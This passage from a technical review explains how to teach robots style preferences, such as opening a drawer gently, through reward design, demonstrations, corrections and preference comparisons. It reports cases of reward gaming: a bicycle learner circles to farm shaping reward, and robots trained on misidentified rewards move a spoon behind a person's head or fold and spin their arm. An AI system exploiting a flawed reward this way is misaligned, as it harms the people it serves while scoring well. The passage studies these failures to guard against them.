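Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to the right policy, but the proof for one family of them needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. They call this condition quite strong, since that difference generally can't be known in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove only that a robot allowed to give up τ at each decision loses at most τ/(1 − γ) in total on the first objective, where γ is the discount per step. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 1, the full value of an open drawer. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for strict priority lacked theoretical guarantees and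 sometimes failed to reach the goal.

The fourth rule counts style only when the task succeeds, like a gate that success opens:

R = success × (1 + λ × gentleness)

If we define gentleness as 1 − speed/0.8, it is 0 for the fast pull and 0.875 for the slow one. The fast pull scores 0.975 whatever λ is, and the slow pull scores 0.815 × (1 + 0.875λ), which is higher for any λ above about 0.22. There is no upper limit on λ, because a shut drawer always scores 0. This holds only when style is written as a bonus. If the engineer multiplies success by (1 − λ × penalty) instead, a large enough λ gives every success a negative score, and the robot leaves the drawer shut again.

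The gate has two drawbacks. A robot that has never opened the drawer learns nothing about gentleness, because all its attempts score 0. And a failed attempt scores 0 whether the robot stopped without causing damage or tore off the handle. An engineer who wants to prevent damage therefore needs a separate penalty for it outside the gate.

A gradual gate eases the first drawback. Lee and colleagues reprint the Isaac Gym reward for a simulated helicopter that has to fly to a target, stay upright and avoid spinning. With d as the distance to the target in metres, the reward is

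R = p × (1 + upright + steady), where p = 1/(1 + d²)

Posture counts in full at the target and a tenth as much three metres away, where p is 0.1. The helicopter gets some feedback on posture from the start, but it gains most by reaching the target. A reward for opening a drawer could similarly use the fraction of the drawer that is open.

### Shaping rewards leave the best behaviour alone

Engineers also add rewards to help a robot learn, such as one for each centimetre the drawer opens. In code, such a shaping reward looks much like a style reward, but it should make the best behaviour easier to find without changing that behaviour, whereas a style reward is meant to change it.

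Careless reward shaping can accidentally change the optimal policy. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the bicycle then earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a learning system for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away. The system rode in circles around the starting point.

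Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the robot for the change when it moves to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, moving away from the goal now subtracts the 3 that moving towards it added. Over a trajectory of n steps, every potential except the first and last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the discounted total is γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(first state) remains. This term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

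For the same reason, a potential can't express a preference for gentleness. Suppose an engineer tries Φ = −v², where v is the handle's speed. Without discounting, the fast pull loses 0.64 in reward as the drawer speeds up from rest and regains it as the drawer stops. The slow pull loses and regains 0.01. Both totals are zero, and they remain zero with discounting, because small rewards along the way make up for the discount on the later gain.

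Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that in tasks that end, the leftover term must not depend on the robot's actions, and that the usual way to ensure this is to set the final potential to zero. Suppose an engineer instead sets Φ to the fraction of the drawer that is open and ends the attempt when it reaches 1. Each successful attempt then earns an extra 0.95^T, which rewards speed a second time. Both limits of the range of λ in which the slow pull earns the higher total reward double, to 1.1 and 40.7, so a robot with λ = 1 goes back to yanking the drawer.

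Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. A useful style reward must be of this other kind, because it can make the robot slow down only by changing the best behaviour. It may therefore also make the robot leave the drawer shut. An engineer can still use both kinds of reward together. A potential based on how far the drawer is open could help the robot through the early failures without changing the range of suitable λ.

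However, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how well training goes. Lee and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on 29 simulated robot tasks, using an existing hand-written reward as the potential. Shaping did no better than training on the task reward alone.

### A constraint that protects the task

Lee and colleagues' own method, HEPO, starts from the observation that hand-written guidance often helps a robot learn but can also lead it astray. Let J be a policy's score on the task and H its score on the guidance. HEPO trains two policies side by side. One, π_H, maximises H alone. The other, π, solves

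maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The main policy may follow the guidance as long as it does the task at least as well as a policy optimized only for the task.

HEPO enforces this with a weight α that changes during training. At each step, the main policy's reward is (1 + α) times the task reward plus the guidance reward. If the main policy does worse on the task than π_H, α rises and the task counts for more. If it does better, α falls, though never below zero. At α = 3, the guidance reward has a quarter of the task reward's weight. The objective is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm sets the weight. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so the second policy doesn't require extra data.

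Across the 29 tasks, HEPO had an average probability of 62 percent of outperforming training on the guidance alone. A fixed weighted sum did slightly worse than the guidance alone. Lee and colleagues suspect that no single weight suits all the tasks. On three tasks they examined more closely, the fixed sum was sensitive to its weight, while HEPO did well across a wide range.

They also asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for the Isaac Gym drawer-opening task in a short time. They then trained robots on all twelve rewards and scored the results on a scale where 1 is the result with the original, carefully tuned reward. Excluding the top and bottom quarters of runs, HEPO averaged 0.94 and standard training on the students' rewards averaged 0.44. Potential-based shaping scored 0.00. HEPO was significantly better for nine of the twelve rewards. Some of the rewards that hurt standard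 training differed from the original mainly in their weights. One gave the penalty on large commands a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. Two others had a sign error that rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet.

These are good results, but Lee and colleagues measured only task success. They used the guidance as a means to that success and did not check whether the finished robot moved as the guidance suggested. HEPO could have scored well even if a student's preference for small commands had no effect on how the robot finally moved.

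The constraint also protects much less when H covers only style. If H rewards only gentleness, π_H learns to leave the drawer shut and J(π_H) is 0. Every policy does at least that well, so the constraint has no effect. α stays at or near zero, leaving an ordinary weighted sum with all the problems described above.

A policy trained on the task alone would be a better reference for style. EIPO, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues compare with theirs, uses such a reference. It did worse than HEPO in their tests, largely because policies trained on the task reward alone were often poor and therefore easy to match. A robot that already opens drawers reliably would be a stronger reference, and the constraint could then keep it from losing that ability while it learns a style. But J would have to be the plain success rate. If J is the discounted score and the reference robot yanks the drawer,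 the slow pull scores 0.815, below the required 0.975, so the constraint forbids the change the user asked for.

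## Learning style from demonstrations and physical corrections

An engineer can tune λ by trial and error, but few users could say what its value should be. They can more easily show what they want by guiding the arm through a slow pull or holding it back when it pulls too fast. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain such behaviour.

### Inferring a weight from a demonstration

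Suppose a person demonstrates a trajectory ξ. The robot assumes that people try to show trajectories that score well on their own reward function but sometimes fall short, and that better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β·R(ξ; w)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′; w))

Here R(ξ; w) is the total reward of the trajectory under the weights w, and the sum covers every trajectory ξ′ the person could have shown. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably people pick the better trajectory. At β = 0 they choose at random, so the robot learns nothing from a demonstration. As β grows, they almost always show the best trajectory. The robot looks for the weights that make the demonstration most likely.

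For example, someone demonstrates the slow pull from the previous section, when they could also have shown the fast pull or left the drawer shut. With the scores from that section, the formula gives these probabilities of seeing the slow pull:

| Weight on the speed penalty | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 39% | 26% |
| λ = 5 | 55% | 99.8% |
| λ = 25 | 45% | 14% |

If the robot initially considers the three values of λ equally likely, one demonstration with β = 1 raises the probability of λ = 5 from 33 to only 39 percent. Ten identical demonstrations raise it to 84 percent. With β = 10, a single demonstration raises it to 72 percent.

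A high β speeds up learning but also lets a person's mistakes mislead the robot more. Suppose the person's true λ is 5, but their hand slips once and they yank the drawer. With β = 1, the yank is 2.7 times less likely under λ = 5 than under λ = 0.2. With β = 10, it is about 180,000 times less likely, so the robot almost rules out the correct value. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a similar pattern with simulated people. A robot that used the wrong β learned their preferences less accurately, especially when it assumed a β of 10 and the true value was 1.

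### Learning from a push

A demonstration covers the whole task, even if the user wants to change only part of it. A push on the arm is more selective. Robots have traditionally yielded to a push like a spring and then returned to their original plan, so the person has to keep pushing. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. Their robot estimates the trajectory the person wants by bending its plan smoothly in the direction of the push. It then shifts the weights:

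new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected trajectory − features of the planned trajectory)

The features are sums over the whole trajectory, and α sets the step size. The robot replans with the new weights and continues the task. The rule follows approximately from the exponential model above if pushing takes effort and the true weights are probably close to the robot's initial ones.

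Suppose the drawer robot starts with a weight of 0 on summed squared speed, so it plans to pull at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The user holds the arm back to 0.2. The summed squared speed is 0.32 for the planned pull and 0.08 for the corrected one, so with α = 5 the new weight is

0 + 5 × (0.08 − 0.32) = −1.2

In the notation of the previous section, λ is now 1.2. With the same discounted reward for an open drawer, the best pull takes 2.0 seconds at 0.2 metres per second, the speed the user wanted. This match depends on α. With α = 1 the robot slows only to 0.45 metres per second, while with α = 20 it slows to 0.09 and the user has to push it the other way to speed it up.

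The example also assumes that the robot recognises that the user wants a slower pull. If the robot assumes that the pull must still finish after half a second, a physical correction meant to slow it can teach it to prefer a faster pull. If the user holds the drawer to 0.6 metres per second for the first quarter of a second, the drawer must then move at 1.0 metre per second to finish on time. This raises the summed squared speed from 0.32 to 0.34, so the update gives speed a positive weight. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended trajectory.

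In a test of the method, ten people taught a robot arm to keep a cup upright, close to the table or away from a laptop. The learning robot took less force and less time to correct than one that yielded and then returned to its plan, and its motion came closer to the target. Participants rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it more predictable. The experimenters had chosen the preferences and given the robot the relevant features, which made the problem considerably easier than it would be at home.

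### Teaching the path and the speed separately

*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) separates the timing of a movement from its path. The user guides the arm by hand through the whole movement, and the robot applies the same update rule to the difference between this demonstration and its own last plan. The path features are height above the table, distance from an obstacle and the side on which the arm passes it. Speed has nine overlapping features, each responding to a different speed, with one set for places near the obstacle and another for places far from it. The robot first finds the best path and then the best timing along it.

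Optimising path and speed together leads to odd trade-offs. A reward for high speed can make the robot take a longer path, and a reward for being in certain places can make the arm linger there to collect more reward. Separating them also makes teaching easier, because the user can show the route without worrying about the pace.

Fourteen people taught a robot arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle in the way they preferred. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds interacting with the arm before they were satisfied. Most wanted a constant medium speed, but at least one wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up there.

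The evidence is weaker for speed than for the path. Optimising the timing could take three minutes, so the study used a simpler version that picked a single preferred speed from one demonstration. A second experiment, which measured accuracy, covered only the path. This matters for a drawer because its rails fix the path of the handle, so most of the style is in the timing.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

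These updates can only change the weights of features the robot already has. If it lacks the feature the user cares about, it attributes the correction to one it does have. Suppose the parent of the sleeping child lets the drawer move at 0.8 metres per second for 35 centimetres, then slows it to 0.1 for the last five to avoid the bang. The robot's only style feature is summed squared speed, which the correction lowers from 0.32 to 0.285. Starting from a weight of 0 with α = 5, the robot slows the whole pull to 0.53 metres per second and still hits the end stop at that speed. The parent makes the same correction again, and the robot slows the whole pull to 0.42. Each correction makes the drawer take longer to open, although the parent never minded the speed of the first 35 centimetres.

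*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) lets the user teach the missing feature directly. The user provides a few feature traces, which are movements along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the user places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, without having to put a number on closeness. A trace of 20 states contains 190 pairs in which the earlier state should score at least as high as the later one, and a neural network learns the feature from such pairs. The robot adds this feature to its list and then learns a weight for it from corrections or demonstrations. In an earlier version, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot asks for traces in response to a correction, so the user presumably knows which aspect of the motion they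 were trying to change.

In an online study with a simulated arm, non-experts taught useful features. But when the robot learned whole rewards from features taught by novices, the advantage over learning without separate features was less clear. Bobu and colleagues expect some features, such as slowing down near objects, to be harder to teach with traces. To teach "too fast near the end stop", for example, the user would have to start the trace with the drawer already moving fast towards the stop, whereas a trace for closeness can start with the arm at rest. If the robot has touch sensors, grip force should be easier, because the user could start with a tight grip and gradually relax it.

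Traces can also be ambiguous, because when a person drags the arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a cup beside it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person change the scene until the motion is acceptable, for example by moving the laptop. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, none of their models learned from arm movements alone that only the laptop mattered. One model learned roughly the right feature from scene edits. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so they have yet to show that ordinary users can do this. Users also can't show how fast a drawer should open by editing the scene, since the robot's speed never changes. They might be able to show when gentleness matters, for instance by replacing wine glasses in the drawer with tea towels and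 then accepting the same fast motion.

### Learning without a list of features

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score states directly, using three kinds of input. A demonstration outlines the whole task, a correction refines one stretch of the motion, and a comparison identifies the better of the robot's own attempts, which may still be poor. To learn from a demonstration, the algorithm makes smoothly distorted copies of it and trains the network to score the original higher. It does the same with a correction, and also trains the network to score the corrected stretch above the one it replaced.

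In simulations with six inputs, two of each kind worked better than any set drawn from only one or two kinds. Corrections were the most useful kind on their own, which Mehta and Losey attribute to the robot being able to improve after each one. Fifteen people then each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks. The combined method beat two of the three alternatives on every task, although the alternatives used different learning algorithms as well as different inputs.

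Mehta and Losey also used simulated people to compare the network with two feature-based methods, one using an update like the one for pushes and the other using feature traces. With all the relevant features available, the feature-based methods did as well as the network or better. With one feature missing, the network matched or beat both, even though the feature-trace method received ten traces in addition to the shared inputs. This counts against teaching features separately, but the test covered only preferences about height, distance from a laptop and the angle of a cup. The network cannot directly penalise speed, because it scores one state at a time and the state consists of positions.

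Adversarial motion priors, the method by which Peng and colleagues learned a style reward from motion clips, also need no named features. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell pairs of successive states in the clips from pairs that the policy produces. Its target output D is 1 for the clips and −1 for the policy. For each pair the policy produces, the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

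This reward is 1 when the discriminator classifies the policy's motion as a clip, 0.75 when its output is midway between the two classes (D = 0), and 0 when it correctly classifies the motion as the policy's. As the policy's motion improves, the discriminator keeps training on the new motion and learns to detect subtler differences.

If the clips show gentle pulls, the discriminator would easily detect a yank, because the handle never moves that fast in the clips. The clips don't have to show the task, since the policy also maximises a separate task reward. However, the discriminator reacts to any difference from the clips, even one that nobody cares about. If every clip shows a grip at the left end of the handle, an equally gentle pull from the right end loses reward. Like Zhou and Dragan's costs, the discriminator compares only successive states, so it can't judge a style such as "pause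 once, wherever you like".

The approach also suits an animation studio with a library of clips better than a user with only a few minutes. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a related method that also trains a discriminator, was one of the alternatives that did worse than Mehta and Losey's own method in their user study. It had only six demonstrations per person to learn from, and teaching and training took more than 15 minutes on average, compared with about 10 for their method.

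### Pushes with an explanation

A user who holds back the drawer could also say why. In 2026, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, combined physical corrections with speech. A language model reads the user's words, along with a description of the scene and of how the correction changed each feature. It picks out the features the user is talking about, proposes a change μ to each weight and states its confidence. The weight of each feature then changes by

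(σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

where Δ is the change in the feature due to the correction, σ² is large when the language model is unsure, and Λ is large for features the user did not mention.

The earlier push changed the summed squared speed by −0.24. If the user says something too vague to help, σ² is very large and the formula reduces to Δ/Λ. With Λ = 0.2, the weight on speed changes by −1.2, the same as for the push alone. If the user says "slower, please" and the language model outputs μ = −2 with σ² = 5, the weight changes by (−1.2 − 2)/2 = −1.6. If the push also raised the arm and changed a height feature by 0.1, the push alone would change the weight on height by 0.5. If Λ is 20 because the user never mentioned height, that weight changes by about 0.005.

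In simulated driving, the method often cut the error in the learned weights by more than 70 percent. The improvement with real people was smaller. Fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while explaining what they wanted. Using both signals gave an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.58 for steering alone and 0.57 for language alone. Participants found the combined method more understandable than steering alone (3.8 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale) but not significantly easier to use. They often spoke in terms that did not match the car's features, such as "move to the right lane". One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and combining the two signals prevented a large wrong update.

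Abi Nader and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 experts corrected a robot arm using a 3D mouse and speech. Both versions with language had lower errors than physical corrections alone. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds, so a drawer that opens in half a second would be open before the explanation took effect. The method still requires the robot's list of features to include the relevant one, so "Don't let it bang" can't help a robot that has no feature for banging.

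### Reading preferences from a collaborator's actions

People who work alongside a robot may reveal their preferences without trying to teach it. In Candon and colleagues' method, PIE, a robot passes pizza ingredients to a person, who assembles the pizza. The preferences concern the order of the ingredients and how many may be in the shared workspace at once. They are stylistic because they do not change the finished pizza, but they do not concern how the arm moves. The robot applies the exponential model to each of the person's actions, treating it as a choice among all the actions available then. The person can also press one of two buttons to approve or reject what the robot does.

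In 100 simulated collaborations per condition, the average error in the weights was 0.15 with both sources, 0.24 with the person's actions alone and 0.25 with the buttons alone. With 21 real participants, who made three pizzas each, the errors were much larger: 0.85 with both, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone. The overall effect of feedback type was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The share of robot actions that conflicted with the person's preferences was 36 percent with both, 33 percent with actions alone and 47 percent with buttons alone. So the person's actions seem to be informative, but the evidence for combining them with buttons comes mostly from simulation.

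### People may not want what they demonstrate

PIE assumes that the same weights describe what people do and what they want the robot to do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar assumption about cars. Fifteen people drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers. They experienced four driving styles, including an aggressive one, a defensive one and, without knowing it, their own. On average, they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own.

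Most participants did not realise this. On each driving task, at least 80 percent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the two correlated at 0.86. But the style they thought was their own correlated at only 0.40 with how they had actually driven.

This is a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because β accounts only for random error. If someone always drives closer to the car in front than they would like as a passenger, more demonstrations make the robot more confident in the wrong distance. Basu notes in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* that training for autonomous cars has traditionally treated demonstrations as representative of optimal driving.

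Basu and colleagues still favour personalisation. They propose learning how a person's preferred style differs from the way they drive, and supplementing demonstrations with other kinds of guidance. They expect users to accept the result easily, since people will probably think that a car driving in their preferred style drives like them. The gap between participants' preferred style and their own was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on another they preferred a less defensive style than their own. The participants were all students, and the simulator gave no sensation of motion.

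The objection may also apply less to robot arms. Drivers demonstrate by doing the task for themselves, whereas someone who guides an arm by hand is deciding how the robot should move. Someone who pushes the arm is reacting to the robot's own behaviour, much as a passenger does when complaining about a car's driving. In the tomato-carrying study by Avaei and colleagues, most participants were satisfied with how the robot moved in new settings after their initial demonstrations. But they had no gentler version to compare at that stage, and passengers in the driving study showed that they preferred defensive driving only when they could compare several styles.

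## Learning style from comparisons between robot trajectories

A person who misjudges their own driving can still take two rides and say which was better. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses such comparisons because people struggle to demonstrate motions for an arm with many joints, or to score a motion numerically. The robot must then infer a reward function from a series of these choices.

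### From choices to a reward

Most methods assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. This is the exponential model from the previous section with only two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(A)) shows that only the gap between the two rewards matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The person picks A 50 percent of the time when the gap is 0, 73 percent when it is 1, and 95 percent when it is 3.

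Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen trajectory preferred to the other)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen trajectory 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen one 1 point lower. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used non-experts' comparisons between short clips to train simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

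### Choosing what to compare

Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so early work concentrated on asking better questions. In the method of Sadigh and colleagues, the robot keeps track of which weights are still plausible and generates the pair of trajectories whose answer should rule out the most, whichever way the person answers:

maximise, over pairs A and B, the smaller of E[1 − P(A)] and E[1 − P(B)]

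Here P(A) is the probability that the person picks A, and E is the average over the weights the robot still considers possible.

As written, this formula reaches its maximum of 0.5 when trajectories A and B are identical, because the Bradley–Terry model then gives each a 50 percent chance under any weights. But the robot learns nothing from comparing identical trajectories. An approximation avoids this problem by replacing P(A) with exp(R(A) − R(B)), capped at 1. For identical trajectories this equals 1, so the pair has a value of 0.

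Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined demonstrations with comparisons. Their method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to narrow down the plausible weights and then comparisons to refine them. One demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 20 comparisons alone in a simulated reaching task, and as well as 30 alone in simulated driving. Three demonstrations were worse than one for reaching, probably because good demonstrations of that task are hard to give.

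Fifteen people then trained a real arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. They judged the arm better at the task after one demonstration and 15 comparisons than after five demonstrations. When trained only on demonstrations, the arm often didn't try to reach the goal, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the box. But people did not find DemPref easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and one participant found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

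### One answer, two preferences

That participant had noticed a real difficulty. "Which is better?" asks about success and style at once, and the answer doesn't separate them.

Take the first drawer formula, R = w1·f1 + w2·f2, where f1 is 1 if the drawer ends up open and f2 is the peak speed of the handle. Suppose that in every comparison one clip shows a slow pull that opens the drawer, with a peak speed of 0.2 metres per second. The other shows a yank at 1.2 metres per second in which the gripper slips off and leaves the drawer half shut. The person always prefers the slow pull. The gap between the two rewards is w1 − w2, so any two weights with the same difference explain the choices equally well:

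| Weights | Slow success over failed yank | Slow success over successful yank | Slow failure over successful yank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = 3, w2 = 0 (only success matters) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| w1 = 0, w2 = −3 (only slowness matters) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| w1 = 5, w2 = +2 (success matters, and faster is better) | 95% | 12% | 0.1% |

More comparisons of the same kind would not rule out the third set of weights, which predicts every answer as well as the other sets do but would make the robot yank the drawer.

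Comparing two clips that match on success isolates the style preference. If both end with the drawer open, the w1 term cancels and the answer depends only on w2. The predictions for such pairs, shown in the middle column of results, differ widely. Similarly, comparing two slow pulls, only one of which opens the drawer, would isolate w1.

Random pairs of clips from a poor policy rarely show two successes, the kind of pair that is useful for learning style. If the robot succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, only 4 percent of random pairs show two successes, while 32 percent pair a success with a failure. At a success rate of 90 percent, the figures are 81 and 18 percent. Comparing random pairs therefore teaches the robot mostly about success while it still fails often, and mostly about style once it usually succeeds.

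However, matched pairs reveal the direction of a preference more readily than its strength, because the Bradley–Terry model infers strength from inconsistency in the person's choices. Suppose w1 is fixed at 1 and the person picks the slow pull every time. Making w2 more negative always lowers the loss, so training keeps lowering it unless something else limits it. Once w2 falls below −5, the slow pull scores below zero and the robot does best by leaving the drawer shut.

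The remedy is to include some pairs in which success and style conflict. If the person also compares the slow pull with a motionless robot, equally often, and always prefers the pull, the loss is lowest when w2 is about −2.5. The slow pull then scores 0.5, the motionless robot 0 and the yank −2, which is the order the person wants.

### Asking about one quality at a time

Researchers can ask people about success and style separately instead of controlling which pairs they see. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show people two full attempts side by side and ask which is better on each of several axes, such as speed, smoothness or damage. Annotators can name the axes themselves in ordinary words.

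A single reward model learns all the axes. Its input is the video of an attempt and the name of an axis l, and its output is a score r(attempt | l). The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, added up over the axes that the annotator judged for that pair:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen attempt preferred on axis l), where the gap is r(chosen | l) − r(other | l)

Training ignores judgements that two attempts are equal on an axis. Because the axis is a phrase rather than a number in a list, the model can relate "fast" to "speed" when different annotators use different words. It scores each moment using everything before it and adds up the scores, so in principle it can also score a style that depends on the past, such as pausing once.

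The robot does not maximise this reward directly. Torne and colleagues use the reward model to score every recorded attempt on every axis, and rescale each axis so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They then fine-tune a vision-language-action model to imitate all the attempts, good and bad, with the scores written into the instruction:

maximise Σ log π(action | state, axis 1: score 1, …, axis K: score K)

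If the robot yanks a drawer, the training instruction for that attempt might be "open the drawer, success: 0.8, gentleness: −1.5". The policy learns what attempts with those scores look like. When using the robot, a person asks for high scores or whichever mixture they want. There is no fixed λ, so the user can change the trade-off without retraining.

The main test ran each method 20 times on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. In the table, "One overall question" refers to the same kind of policy with a single "which is better?" score. It received about the same total number of answers, except on the shorts task, where collecting that many was impractical.

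| Success rate | Freeform preferences | One overall question | Imitation plus successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The average is 38 percentage points above the next best method's. The overall question did badly because people have no consistent way to rank attempts that fail in different ways. With the toast, for example, one attempt might use the fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People can easily say which attempt was cleaner and which got the toast onto the plate.

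On the table task, methods trained only on success learned where everything goes, but the robot often dropped the plates instead of setting them down. If the plates don't break, this is a failure of style in the sense used here.

However, the 38-point lead is in success, which measures style only indirectly. The cube task also favours the new method, because each bowl was an axis and a single overall score cannot represent which bowl the user wants at a given time. Without that task, the new method still leads the next best by 33 points.

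In one simulated task, how the policy used the reward mattered far more than how many different questions people answered. The task was to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order. Policies trained with freeform preferences succeeded 84 percent of the time, and those trained with as many answers to a single overall question succeeded 79 percent of the time. With three training runs each and standard errors of 9 and 6 points, that is no clear difference. When Torne and colleagues instead averaged the axes of the same multi-axis reward and trained the policy to favour attempts with a high average, success fell to 18 percent.

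Separate axes had a clearer advantage when the robot had to combine qualities. In another simulated task, the robot places a nut on one of two pegs. The recorded attempts included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy trained on separate axes took about 253 time steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on the same number of overall answers. It had applied what it learned about speed on the left peg to the right one. A robot that has seen gentle pulls only on kitchen drawers would need the same ability to open a filing cabinet gently.

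Annotators named their own axes for the toast task. They made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of trajectories, using 41 labels that fell into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed came up most often. The experimenters set the axes in advance for the other three real tasks, so the evidence that people can supply good axes themselves comes mostly from the toast task.

The annotators first judged the shorts-folding policy on whether it made each fold. As the policy improved, they shifted to judging wrinkles and final alignment. This fits the arithmetic above, since style becomes easier to compare once most attempts succeed.

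People watched the two videos once and then answered several questions, so each answer took a little over half as long as a single overall answer. At that rate, answering five questions about a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as answering one.

The method relies on the user to request sensible scores. A request for a drawer opening two standard deviations above average in both speed and gentleness may not resemble any attempt in the data. Success is also just another axis, so the robot isn't guaranteed to prioritize opening the drawer over moving gracefully. For the real tasks, the reward model receives only some of the frames from two cameras and no touch readings, so it could miss a short jolt or a crushing grip.

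### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Even when people answer a separate question about gentleness, the reward model may learn to reward something else that the gentle clips have in common. For example, if the robot holds the left end of the handle in every gentle clip, the model may learn to reward that grip. Researchers call this causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning.

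In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues showed how serious reward misidentification can be. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three tasks, tested the models on unseen comparisons, and then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
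|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, where being further towards the back of the head also meant being closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favor positions further back, so the robot got a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the model had learned a slight link between fast joint movement and good attempts, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

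The learned reward scored this behaviour above successful feeding (277 against 124), so the training algorithm was not at fault. The model had been accurate on the kinds of attempts in its data, but maximising the reward led the robot into situations the data did not cover. A drawer robot could fail in the same way. If every clip shows a moving drawer, a model may correctly learn that slower is better between 0.2 and 1.2 metres per second, then extend the rule to zero and reward the robot for never moving the drawer.

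High accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximise. In one test by Tien and colleagues, models with 99.5 percent accuracy on such comparisons led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data, which had 98.5 percent accuracy. Noise in the simulated people's choices lowered the robot's performance much more than it lowered the model's accuracy. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, generally helped.

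Missing inputs can be just as harmful. In a separate feeding test, Tien and colleagues removed the food's position from the reward model's inputs. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the position was included. Yet a robot that maximised the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time, even though it could not observe the food. A robot may therefore be able to act gently without a sensor that the reward model needs to learn gentleness.

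On the itch task, more data, a larger network, perfectly consistent choices and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to solve the problem. Performance rose sharply only when the experimenters added an input for whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. This supports the idea, from the work on feature traces, of teaching the robot a complex feature separately before it learns how much that feature matters.

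### Asking for the reason

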